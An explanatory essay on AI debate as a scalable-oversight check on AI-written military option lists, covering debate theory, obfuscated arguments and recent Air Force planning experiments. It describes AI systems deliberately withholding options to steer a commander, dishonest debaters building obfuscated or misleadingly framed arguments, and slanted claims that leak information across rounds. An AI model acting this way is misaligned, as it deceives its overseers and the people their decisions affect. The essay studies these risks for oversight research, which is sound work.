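# AI debate and opposing advocates as a check on one-sided option lists

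## Courses of action, omitted options and debate before a judge

In AI debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, and the winner receives a reward. It belongs to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018, on the theory that a judge can settle an argument between two experts even when the judge could not have worked out the answer alone.

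AI debate could be used in military planning. The staff usually drafts several courses of action, which are candidate plans outlined in enough detail to compare, and the commander, who seldom invents a plan, chooses among them. Whoever writes this option list has a good deal of influence over the decision, because the commander cannot choose a plan they have not seen. AI systems have begun to write such lists. Supporters of debate expect a second system, arguing against the first, to name whatever the first left out. Sceptics doubt that a commander could check the arguments that would decide the debate. Others think that separately drafted options and plain criticism would achieve the same result without a debate. Most of the evidence comes from question answering, courtrooms and laboratory studies of management, and very little comes from military headquarters.

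### How a staff builds and tests an option list

The US Army's military decision-making process has seven steps, from receipt of a mission to a written order, and the middle steps deal with options. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, an Army staff guide from December 2020, describes them in practical detail. The Army's *Military Decision-Making Process* handbook cites the May 2022 edition of the parent doctrine, field manual FM 5-0.

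The commander starts to shape the list of options before anyone drafts one. After the staff has analysed the mission, the commander issues planning guidance, which can name courses of action to examine, rule others out and, when time is short, limit their number. At this stage the staff also proposes the criteria for comparing the options later, such as expected casualties or the hours the enemy will need to reach a given line. Fixing the criteria this early removes one source of bias, because nobody can then choose criteria to suit the option they prefer.

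Planners next draft the options. They weigh friendly strength against the enemy's, pick the operation that would accomplish the mission directly, arrange supporting operations around it and assign forces to each. If the guidance is vague, the guide suggests listing every offensive or defensive task and every form of manoeuvre, then keeping those that the terrain, the enemy and the available forces allow. A staff can split into teams with one option each, which is quick but means each team doesn't know what the others are doing, or everyone can work on every option, which takes much longer.

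Each draft must pass five tests:

- *Feasible*: the unit can carry it out with the resources it has.
- *Acceptable*: it is worth the cost and the risk.
- *Suitable*: it solves the problem, legally and ethically.
- *Distinguishable*: it differs significantly from the other options.
- *Complete*: it covers the critical parts of the problem from start to finish.

Planners rework or drop a draft that fails. The Marine Corps uses the same five criteria, and the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* defines them in almost the same terms. In the Marine Corps University's *COA War Game*, a training course, a plan must then also meet the commander's own criteria, such as limits on casualties, speed or political considerations.

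The commander hears a briefing on the surviving options and may accept some, reject them all or build a new one from parts of several. The staff then war-games each option in turns of action, reaction and counteraction, with the intelligence officer playing the enemy and trying, within reason, to win. Officers must not compare options at this stage, and they should not defend a plan just because they wrote it. Afterwards, the staff measures the options against the criteria and recommends one, and the commander decides.

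None of the five tests requires planners to ask which options are missing from the list. Planners apply four of them to one option at a time, and the fifth, distinguishability, compares an option only with others on the list. Completeness concerns whether a single plan covers the problem, so every plan on a list can pass that test while the best plan is absent.

Other parts of the procedure can lead to options beyond the list, including writing out every form of manoeuvre and the commander's power to reject every option. The U.S. Army guide also describes a red team, a group trained to analyse plans independently, whose job includes fully exploring alternatives. But according to the guide, many staffs lack a red team. A commander must also suspect that something better exists before rejecting every option on the list.

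### What AI systems now contribute

AI tools have been used in this procedure mainly for drafting. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early design from the US Army's research laboratory. Goecks and Waytowich gave GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model, excerpts of doctrine, the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit. Within seconds it returned several courses of action, each with a name, a purpose and a sketch. A user then picked one and refined it by typing comments. Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, where a task force had to cross a river using some of its four bridges. They reported that the system produced sounder plans than a human expert or earlier machine-learning programs, and produced them faster.

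A game against a scripted defender is weak evidence about a real headquarters, but its design shows how options can be missing without anyone hiding them. The program could give a unit only two kinds of order: advance on a point and fight whatever it met, or engage a particular enemy unit. Each unit kept its order until the battle ended or a new plan replaced the old one, so no single plan could have a unit hold back and strike later. Every list therefore lacked plans of this kind before the model wrote anything.

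The US Air Force has since tested planning tools against its own staff in the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In the second round, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. The general who described the results called the errors subtle, such as relying on the wrong sensor for the weather. Officials gave a more favorable account in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, putting the tools' accuracy on a par with that of human teams. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also had faults.

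The tools did better in the third round, in September 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied them, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports for the Air Force that the tools produced courses of action in less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's were viable and tactically valid. The humans took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their courses of action met that standard.

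Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave most of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose unfamiliar problems to strain the humans, one of whom was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from unclassified substitutes for real data. The company that made the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written documents beforehand so that its software could process them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is one of the programme's 13 steps towards an executable plan. The gap between 97 and 48 per cent probably overstates the machine's lead over a practised staff on familiar ground. The problems were also meant for crews who must answer within the hour,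 while an army staff planning a larger operation has more time and more to debate.

DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* describes three programs that the Air Force ran in sequence in May 2026. The first identified objects in the incoming data, the second matched them with available forces, and the third generated courses of action. The results are preliminary, though one captain said his team could now finish five or six taskings in the time that one used to take. Ohlund said the aim was to put the best possible "menu of decisions" before the right commander. In another round in July, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action quickly, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. An option can be lost early in a chain like the one from May.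 If the matching program never pairs a type of transport with the task, even a good final program cannot build a plan around it.

All the published accuracy figures cover only the options that the tools produced, so a tool could score 97 per cent on viability and still leave out the best plan every time. Generating many options does not guarantee that a commander will see the best one either. According to the U.S. Air Force, two vendors in the second round each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, more than any commander will read. Some person or program has to cut them to a handful, and could discard a good plan as easily as the tool could fail to generate it.

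Few other evaluations are public. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, attribute the shortage to security rules and commercial secrecy. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, warns planners against relying too much on whatever a program can count, and cites the American body counts in Vietnam as a cautionary case. Evaluations of option lists could also measure the wrong thing, because viability rates are easier to count than missing options.

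### The garrison and the missing barges

Suppose a garrison must receive supplies by a deadline. An AI system gives the commander three courses of action: a road convoy, an airdrop, and a two-day wait before any attempt. The convoy has a 60 per cent chance of success, the airdrop 50 per cent and the wait 35 per cent. The list omits river barges, which would have a 75 per cent chance. The commander knows none of these figures, which are included only to show the reader how much the omission lowers the chance of success.

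The staff can apply the procedure to this list without error. Suppose all three options pass the five tests. The planners use a war game to find where the enemy might ambush the convoy, and they add an escort. They then compare the options and correctly rank the convoy first of the three. The commander approves it and gives up 15 percentage points, but an inspector who later reviewed the paperwork would find no mistake.

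The barge plan is an omitted option, meaning a feasible course of action that is not on the list but is at least as good as the best one listed. If the river were frozen, or if the barges had a 55 per cent chance, the commander would lose nothing by their absence. Comparing plans by a single number is a simplification. A real staff would also weigh casualties, time and complexity, and whether the barges are "at least as good" would then depend partly on how much weight the commander gives each.

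A one-sided option presentation sets up a choice so that it favours one option. One way to do this is to leave the barges out. Another is to describe the options unevenly, giving the barges two lines about low water and exposed banks while the convoy gets a map, a timetable and a remedy for every risk. The third is to list the favoured plan beside alternatives that nobody would pick. The garrison's list already does this to some extent, since the two-day wait does little except make the list longer. A careful reader may notice thin descriptions and weak alternatives because the evidence is on the page, but an omission leaves no such evidence.

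A system can omit the barge plan deliberately or unintentionally. In deliberate steering, it has the plan among its candidates but withholds it because its training, its instructions or an intruder's tampering has led it to promote the convoy. In an innocent blind spot, it never had the plan, perhaps because nobody entered the barges in the transport database or because the doctrine in its prompt covers only roads and aircraft. The commander sees the same three options in either case and cannot tell which has happened, so a useful check has to work for both.

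However, the second system can catch steering only if it is free of whatever biased the first, and a copy of the same model may not be. To catch a blind spot, it needs information or ideas that the first system lacked. An opponent that uses the same transport database may well miss the barges too, however large the reward for finding them.

### The debate procedure and its variants

A debate starts with a question, here which course of action is most likely to get supplies to the garrison by the deadline. Two AI advocates, called debaters in the AI papers, each argue for one side. They take turns, usually for a fixed number of rounds, and can answer each other's arguments. One might argue that the road is open, and the other that it crosses a bridge within range of enemy artillery. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model, and in this setting would usually be the commander. After the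 last turn, the judge decides for one side. The winner receives a reward and the loser a penalty, for example plus one and minus one.

The advocates are rewarded during training, when developers run the exercise repeatedly and adjust the systems towards whatever wins verdicts. A commander who later uses the trained advocates need not reward them. Users can also instruct existing models to argue without this training, which keeps the form of a contest but removes the reward for winning. In training, the reward depends on the judge's verdict, not on what happens to the garrison, so training favours better plans if judges tend to recognise them and otherwise favours whatever persuades.

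Whether the barges come up depends heavily on who chooses the answers. In free-answer debate, each advocate chooses which option to propose. If the first proposes the convoy, the second may propose the airdrop, or the barges if it has found them, and the commander can then rule for the barges. In assigned-side debate, each advocate must defend one of two fixed answers, such as the convoy and the airdrop. This suits experiments, because a researcher who knows which answer is right can score the judge. But the barges cannot win, because the commander must choose between the convoy and the airdrop. An advocate might mention the barges in passing, but the airdrop's advocate has little to gain by praising a third plan.

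In proposer-critic debate, one system proposes an answer and the other assesses or attacks it. The outcome depends heavily on what the critic is rewarded for. If it is rewarded for finding flaws in the convoy plan, it will concentrate on the bridge, which can leave the commander with a discredited plan and no alternative. Rewarding it for showing that a better option exists gives it a reason to look at the river.

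The usual comparison for all of these is consultancy, in which a single AI system argues one case to the judge with no opponent to reply, though the judge may be able to question it. A commander who receives a list and a recommendation from one AI system, and can question it, is already in a similar position. For the garrison, then, adding an opponent is worthwhile only if the commander learns of the barges more often that way than by questioning the first system.

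## The case for debate: an opponent can name what was left out

A commander who questions the system that wrote an option list is asking it to report its own omissions. Debate adds a second system that can win by naming them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) meant debate to cover proposed actions as well as questions, though they were not writing about military planning. OpenAI's shorter account for general readers, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes a second AI system pointing out flaws in any action the first proposes.

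The case for debate starts from a limit on human supervision. People can train a system by demonstration if they can do the task themselves. If they can't, they can still score its attempts as long as they can recognize a good one, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point these out, but its criticisms may also have flaws that need pointing out. Debate continues this exchange until the person can decide.

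### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the question of where to go on vacation. One system, Alice, answers Alaska. A person who hears only that answer can't tell whether a better destination exists. The second system, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side resigns because it doesn't expect anything else it could say to change the person's mind.

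Bob's first move is to propose Bali instead. He doesn't criticize Alaska, but his proposal is enough to defeat it if the person prefers Bali. Irving and colleagues point out that if the person could correctly rank any two destinations, two moves would be enough to find the best one. If Alice named anything less than the best, Bob could win by naming somewhere better, so Alice could win only by opening with the best. The person would need to compare only the two places named.

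The passport comes up because people can't always rank a pair correctly. The traveller had forgotten about the passport and didn't know about the expedited service, so feeling sure after the second or third statement would have been a poor reason to stop the debate.

The debate also follows a single line of argument. Neither debater lists Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers, and if Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they have in mind fully trained systems that already use the best arguments available. A headquarters would probably want a looser rule, so that an advocate who thinks of the barges late does not lose for mentioning them.

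This is free-answer debate, so neither system has to defend a bad answer, and both may choose Alaska. Irving and colleagues also treat debate mainly as a way to train systems, so a user can stop after the opening answers. If training has worked, a system that would lose the debate by proposing the convoy has learned to propose the barges first, and the commander doesn't need to hear the argument.

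### What a limited judge can settle

The formal case for debate comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory they take as the input grows. Theorists treat a computation as manageable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program, so the judge can do only a modest amount of work.

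NP is the class of problems for which a "yes" has a short proof that such a judge can check. Suppose a supply officer asks whether one truck can visit 40 outposts and return within 500 kilometres. Finding a route may take an enormous search, but the officer can check a proposed route by adding up the distances. If no such route exists, an adviser has nothing comparable to show the officer, because the claim is about every possible route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that most theorists believe negative claims like this have no short proofs in general, though nobody has proved it.

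So a judge who checks one short argument from one adviser can settle only NP questions. The judge H accepts a question q when some argument x passes the check, or in symbols, ∃x H(q, x).

With an opponent, Alice chooses an argument x, Bob chooses a reply y, and the judge considers both. Alice can be sure of winning only if some argument survives every possible reply: ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). The holiday example has this form because the best destination is the one that no other destination beats. The judge compares only two places, but Bob could have named any place, so with perfect play Alice's choice wins only if no other place beats it.

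Each further move adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, because a computer can test candidate proofs one at a time and erase each before trying the next. Theorists think PSPACE is much larger than NP, though this too is unproven. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer. Their proof uses a textbook result that every such problem can be rewritten as a question about who wins a game of alternating moves.

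They use an example about counting prime numbers to show how a weak judge can get so far, and the same method works for crates. Suppose a depot holds 1,024 sealed crates and Alice claims that 600 contain ammunition. Alice must give a count for each half of the depot, say 310 and 290, and the judge checks that they add up to 600. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then gives counts for the two halves of that half, and Bob chooses again. After ten splits they are arguing about one crate, which the judge opens. The judge has checked ten sums and opened one crate, and a depot twice the size would need only one more split. If Alice's total was true, Alice can give true counts all the way down and Bob cannot win.

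### The assumptions behind the result

Bob can win the argument about the crates only if he knows which count is false. The proof guarantees that he does by assuming that both sides have unlimited computing power and always make the best possible move. Real systems meet neither assumption, and Irving and colleagues call the complexity result an analogy. They base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," and add that only evidence can settle whether this holds in a particular setting. It holds in the depot, where one false total commits Alice to a false count at every split. It may fail when an argument is so tangled that an honest opponent can't find the flaw, which is the sceptics' main objection.

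The judge must also get the last and simplest dispute right. Narrowing the debate to a depth gauge's reading doesn't help if the commander misreads the gauge.

The advocates need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Irving and colleagues would ensure this by using the same model on both sides. But when the task is to list options, two copies of the same model may overlook the same ones. A commander who brings in a different model to look for the barges may get a wider search, but with advocates who are less evenly matched.

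Training also has to produce something close to optimal play. OpenAI conceded in 2018 that nothing guarantees this, though similar training had worked for Go and other games. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) removes part of the difficulty by setting out debates in which the side with the correct answer can expect the higher reward even when it has limited computing time. That makes honesty the better strategy for a realistic machine, but training still has to find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the PSPACE result and argues that research on supervising AI should centre on learning.

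Chance is a further difficulty, and an important one for military plans. Irving and colleagues note that splitting a dispute in half works for a simulation only if each step has one correct outcome. When steps involve luck, a dishonest advocate can choose bad luck every time. Suppose a simulated convoy passes ten checkpoints, with a one-in-four chance of delay at each. An advocate could present a run in which the convoy is delayed at all ten. No single delay would look suspicious, but the odds against the whole run are about a million to one. An opponent could answer with a more typical run, but Irving and colleagues warn that the same reply also works against an honest sample, and they leave the problem open. So debate is better suited to establishing that the barges exist and can float than that their chance of success is 75 per cent rather than 55.

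### One counterexample is enough

Irving and colleagues' argument applies fairly directly to option lists, although they did not apply it that way themselves. A staff that recommends the convoy as the best plan available is claiming that no feasible plan is better, including plans nobody has written down. Proving this would mean examining every feasible plan, but one counterexample refutes it. An opponent who names the barges and shows that they would do better wins without having to find every omitted plan or explain why the first system left the barges out. The argument therefore applies equally whether that system omitted them to steer the decision or simply overlooked them.

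Once the opponent names the barges, the convoy's advocate may answer that the river is too shallow for loaded barges, an objection like the missing passport. The opponent may then produce that morning's depth gauge reading, as Bob produced the expedited service. The commander only needs to follow the dispute to a point that someone can check, even without having thought of river transport or knowing much about it.

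If the opponent names nothing, the commander has learned less. If the opponent played optimally, its silence would prove that the convoy was best, because it would have named any better option. With a real opponent, the strength of that evidence depends on how well the opponent can find missing options. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, made the general point in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a win is evidence for an answer only if the opponent is raising all the relevant criticisms.

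An opponent's silence is stronger evidence that no better option is missing if the opponent usually finds missing options. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 100 option lists lack a better option, and that the opponent never persuades the commander of a false one. An opponent that finds and establishes seven in ten of the missing options will stay silent on 12 of those 40 lists and on the 60 that lack nothing, so its silence lowers the chance that a better option is missing from 40 per cent to about 17 per cent. An opponent that finds and establishes only one in ten will stay silent on 36 of the 40, and its silence lowers the chance only to 37.5 per cent. The commander cannot tell from the silence which kind of opponent it is, so somebody has to measure how often an opponent finds options that are known to be missing.

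### The wording of the question

Even a perfect opponent cannot win by arguing for the barges if the question excludes them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) lists the question and the permitted answers among the things a debate's designer controls. For the garrison, three natural wordings of the question give different results even if both advocates argue perfectly and the commander makes no mistakes.

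Suppose first that the commander asks, "Convoy or airdrop?" In this assigned-side debate, one debater argues for the convoy and the other for the airdrop, so neither can argue for the barges. The debate reaches the right answer to the commander's question, the convoy, but the commander never hears that the barges are a better plan.

"Is the convoy the best on this list?" sounds more searching. It tests a universal claim, but one that covers only three options. To refute it, the opponent must show that the airdrop or the two-day wait is better. Neither is, so the correct answer is yes. If the opponent brings up the barges anyway, the convoy's advocate can truthfully reply that they aren't on the list, and a commander who sticks to the question must rule for the convoy. This wording could do more harm than a plain choice between two plans, because people can easily remember that the convoy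 was judged "best" and forget the words "on this list".

The commander could instead ask, "Is there any feasible option better than the convoy?" The correct answer to this question is yes, because the barges are such an option. The advocate for yes has to name a plan, which the advocate for no then has to attack. Of the three wordings, only this one makes the outcome of the debate depend on the barges.

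This wording also has drawbacks. The answer is yes if any option beats the convoy, so the opponent can win with a plan that has a 62 per cent chance and never mention the barges. The commander can guard against this by asking again with the winning plan in place of the convoy, and repeating until nobody can name anything better. Each repetition takes time, and a plan could become infeasible while the commander waits for a verdict.

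The staff also has to define "feasible" and "better" before the debate starts. If the commander's planning guidance has ruled out any operation on the river, the barges are not a valid counterexample, and the opponent should argue about the guidance instead. If "better" could mean faster, safer or cheaper, each advocate will choose the meaning that suits its side. The Army's practice of fixing the criteria before anyone drafts an option would help.

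Some comparisons will remain too close to settle. Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward an advocate for admitting ignorance, but only if it can defend the admission, since otherwise "nobody can know" would win every debate. In the garrison example, one advocate might argue that nobody can establish the river's depth before the deadline, and the other could defeat that argument by showing how to measure it in an hour.

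### Reading digits from a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small image-recognition program that received only a few pixels of each image. They trained it in advance on randomly chosen non-black pixels and then left it unchanged. It classified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels and 48.2 per cent of the time from four.

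In the debates, two players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false digit of its choice. Both declared their digits at the start, then took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time. The judge chose whichever declared digit better fitted the pixels it had seen. The players were search programs that had full access to the judge and tried thousands of continuations before each move, so they came close to the optimal play that the theory assumes. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four.

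This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge had to pick one digit out of ten with random pixels but only one out of two in the debates. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar declared no digit, the judge chose among all ten, and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. Accuracy was then 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. Debate still helped, but by roughly half as much or less. They credit the declaration with preventing the liar from changing its story during the game, but it also removed eight possible answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

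The experiment resembles a real argument because the liar could not invent pixels, only choose which true ones to show. An adviser can likewise mislead a commander with true statements, for example by mentioning every ambush on the river road and none on the convoy's. In one game shown by OpenAI, the image was a 5 and the liar revealed the pixels along its bottom curve, which would also fit a 6. The honest player revealed pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none. According to OpenAI, an image will usually contain more pixels that convincingly support the truth than a lie.

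Kovařík and Carey modeled this kind of game mathematically, with advocates who reveal true facts one at a time. They proved that the judge reaches the right answer if each advocate has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact. With even one turn too few, the judge can be completely wrong. Suppose the barge plan works only if all six of its conditions hold, the judge initially gives each condition a 50% chance, and each side has three turns. The barges' advocate confirms three conditions, while the opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts. The judge then gives the plan a one-in-eight chance of working, although all six conditions hold.

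Advocates who can use language have a way round this, so the pixel game understates the case for debate in one respect. The barges' advocate can assert all six conditions in one sentence and challenge the opponent to say which is false, so one check may settle the matter. Kovařík and Carey leave such broad claims out of their model but think they are critical to debate's success. Irving and colleagues built a game for people in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue in words before a judge who cannot see it. Each player can reveal one pixel to the judge. When OpenAI staff played it informally, the honest player tended to win, but Irving and colleagues left formal experiments for later.

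In other respects the pixel game was easier than a headquarters debate would be. The judge could trust every pixel, whereas a report that four barges are ready may be out of date or false, and debating it is of little use unless somebody can check. Pixels also don't have to be put into words. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that an advocate can help the judge reach a correct verdict and still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In their mathematical model, an advocate can slant each claim too slightly to affect who wins, but the slants carry information about some other matter, and that information builds up over the rounds. An advocate could be right about the barges but argue the case in a way that gives the commander a distorted view of the air crews, which then affects the next decision.

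The rules also favoured certain lies. Players could reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest player could never point to an empty space where an 8 would have had a stroke. The liar's wins were concentrated on 8s and 9s, which Irving and colleagues think is probably due to this restriction. A headquarters that accepts sightings as evidence but has no way to present a search that found nothing would give a similar advantage to an advocate who claims the enemy holds the riverbank.

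The pixel game left out no options, which is the most important difference when the concern is omission. The judge knew all ten possible digits, and one player always had the right answer from the start. The experiment measured how well a judge chooses once somebody has proposed the truth, but the garrison's opponent has to think of the barges before the judge can consider them.

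## The case against: arguments the judge cannot check

Suppose the opponent has told the commander about the barges. The convoy's advocate replies with a long, orderly argument about the river, concluding that they would never arrive in time. The opponent is sure this is wrong, because barges of the same size made the trip last spring, but it can't find the mistake in the argument. Sceptics expect this to happen often on complicated subjects. Their main evidence comes from researchers who were trying to make debate work.

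### Tricks that the rules can block

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes trials in which human debaters argued before human judges about physics problems, such as ones involving icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. Barnes and Christiano wanted judges who could reason but knew little physics. The online workers they first hired judged poorly, so they switched to people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly but missed at least one easy physics problem.

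Dishonest debaters had several ordinary tricks, such as keeping the conversation away from the weak part of their case. Barnes and Christiano responded with a stricter format, in which each side lists its claims, the other side objects to particular ones, and one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

Shifting definitions needed a different remedy. The convoy's advocate might say that the river is "too shallow to navigate", then decide later whether this meant too shallow for any boat or only for a fully loaded barge at night. Under the revised rules, the organisers save a copy of an AI advocate whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can question this copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. An advocate that never settled on a meaning will probably contradict itself.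 Nobody can save a copy of a person, so in human debates a teammate who had read only as far as the original statement could answer instead.

Misleading framing is harder to attack because every claim may be true, as in the pixel game, so an opponent who has to dispute one of them loses. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer the claims support when taken together, and the opponent can choose to argue about that instead.

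Barnes and Christiano also changed the scoring. If something has a 98 per cent chance of happening and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99 per cent, the exaggeration will look like the better forecast 98 times out of 100. They therefore scored probabilities with a rule that penalises confident errors heavily, so that exaggerating lowers a debater's score on average.

A headquarters could adopt most of these rules whatever it thinks of debate in general. But Barnes and Christiano found one trick they could not block.

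### Knowing that an argument is wrong without knowing where

An obfuscated argument has a false conclusion and a flaw so hard to locate that an honest opponent cannot point to it. In the cases that worried Barnes and Christiano, both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. A few bad steps are enough to break the argument, but it is too large for anyone to find them by searching. The honest opponent can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

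A dishonest opponent can also claim that a long, sound argument contains a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is sound or obfuscated, the judge hears one side call it reliable and the other insist that it contains a mistake. Every step the judge examines looks fine in both cases, because nearly all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct.

A debater can know that an argument fails without knowing where. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published number more than 600 digits long. A standard test quickly shows that the number has factors other than itself and one, but no known practical method can find them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims first that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, then that it has none above X. An honest opponent knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

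Barnes and Christiano admit that this example probably wouldn't fool a judge for long. The honest side could explain that factoring is much harder than testing, so nobody should be impressed that a search found nothing. Knowledge that comes from experience is harder to defend. A bargeman with 20 years on the river may be right that the trip is possible but have no argument that a stranger could check step by step.

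Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for building these arguments. Suppose a debater wants to defend the false claim that the barges cannot arrive in time. The debater picks a fact that is about as likely as not, such as that the current at the narrows exceeds four knots, and then asserts both that it does and that *if* it does, the barges cannot arrive in time. In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever the part after "if" is false. So if the current is slow, only the first assertion is false. If it is fast, only the second is, because the barges can in fact arrive in time. An opponent who doesn't know the current can't tell which one to attack. Splitting each assertion again in the same way gives four, and five rounds give 32. Exactly one of the 32 is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

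The researchers built looser versions of such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, which is fairly strong evidence that people can construct them. It is weaker evidence of how often these arguments would win, because the researchers report no success rate and had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. In debates without strict rules, it was even less clear how useful the arguments would be, since a dishonest debater had easier tricks available.

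### Forty claims about a river

Suppose the convoy's advocate argues against the barges with 40 subclaims about depth, current and exposure to enemy fire. The subclaims form a chain. The gauge reading gives the depth at the bend, the depth limits the load, the load determines the number of trips, and so on to the conclusion that the last barge would arrive after the deadline. One subclaim is false, so the argument doesn't support that conclusion.

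The opponent can examine only four of the argument's 40 subclaims before the commander has to decide, and it must choose them at random. It has a 10 per cent chance of picking the false one. Otherwise it must report that the four it examined were correct, which makes the argument look better than it did before.

The commander could try to judge the chain as a whole. If each of the 40 subclaims looks 99 per cent certain and errors in them are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 67 per cent (0.99 to the power of 40). So there is about a one-in-three chance of a mistake somewhere, although the commander has found nothing to object to. If each subclaim were only 96 per cent certain, the chance that all 40 hold would drop to about 20 per cent. Such small differences matter in practice. In one honest physics argument that Barnes and Christiano laid out in part, the largest disagreement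 at any end point was roughly 100 per cent against 96. They thought judges would often need to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, which is hard for somebody who doesn't know the subject.

Multiplying the probabilities protects the commander from false certainty, but it doesn't separate good arguments from bad ones. A planner with a sound case against another river plan might also need 40 steps, each 99 per cent certain, and would get the same 67 per cent.

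A staff could check 40 subclaims in a day, but checking becomes harder when each depends on further claims. If each of the 40 rested on 40 more, there would be 1,600 to examine, and four checks would cover 0.25 per cent of them. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only with arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough that a few mistakes would not matter. In complexity terms, realistic debaters reach only the class MA instead of PSPACE. MA is roughly the set of problems with a short proof that a judge can check using some random choices. If someone can check every step, the debaters might as well write out their full arguments for a checker.

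### A good plan rejected and a bad one approved

The chain of river claims removes a good omitted option, and a similar chain can also promote a bad one. Suppose the opponent has not found the barges and instead proposes unmanned rafts, released upstream at dusk to reach the garrison by dawn. It supports the rafts with 40 subclaims that must all be true, but one is false. The convoy's advocate knows that rafts like these always run aground but can't say which subclaim is false.

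A commander who tends to believe long arguments will give up the barges in one case and, in the other, choose rafts with almost no chance over a convoy with a 60 per cent chance. A commander who distrusts all long arguments will avoid the rafts but may still give up the barges, because the honest argument for them could be long too. It has to cover the boats, the crews, the locks, the depth and the guns, and the convoy's advocate can always claim that it must contain an error somewhere.

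General distrust therefore favours the options already on the list. If the system that wrote the list can make the dispute over the barges too complicated to settle before the deadline, the commander will probably send the convoy, even without being convinced that the barges would fail.

Option lists also invite a milder form of the problem. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a system asked to "find me the best X" offers the best answer it has found so far, even though it predicts that more work would probably turn up a better one. The commenter suggests giving each side more resources in turn to see whether the answer changes. If the opponent proposes the barges once it has twice as long to search, its earlier failure to mention them was little evidence that no better option existed.

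### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras answered part of the objection in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. One side writes out every step of its reasoning in a form a person could judge. The opponent points to a step it considers false, and the judge examines only that step. The judge's work stays constant however long the argument is, and the honest side needs only slightly more computation than the task itself. Even unlimited computation gives the dishonest side no advantage.

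The procedure also deals with luck, a problem Irving and colleagues had left open. An advocate who runs a simulation must state a probability for each uncertain step, and the two sides then generate a random number jointly, so neither can choose the outcome. If the opponent thinks a stated probability is wrong, the judge tests it by drawing repeated samples. In the version that Holland and colleagues restate, this can take millions of samples. The judge can draw that many from a computer simulation, but not from a real event such as a night on the river.

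This reply holds only if the honest side can write out the complete argument or go through the one its opponent has written, which is a lot of work. With the river claims, the honest side has to examine 40 rather than four, so the procedure saves time for the commander but not for the honest side.

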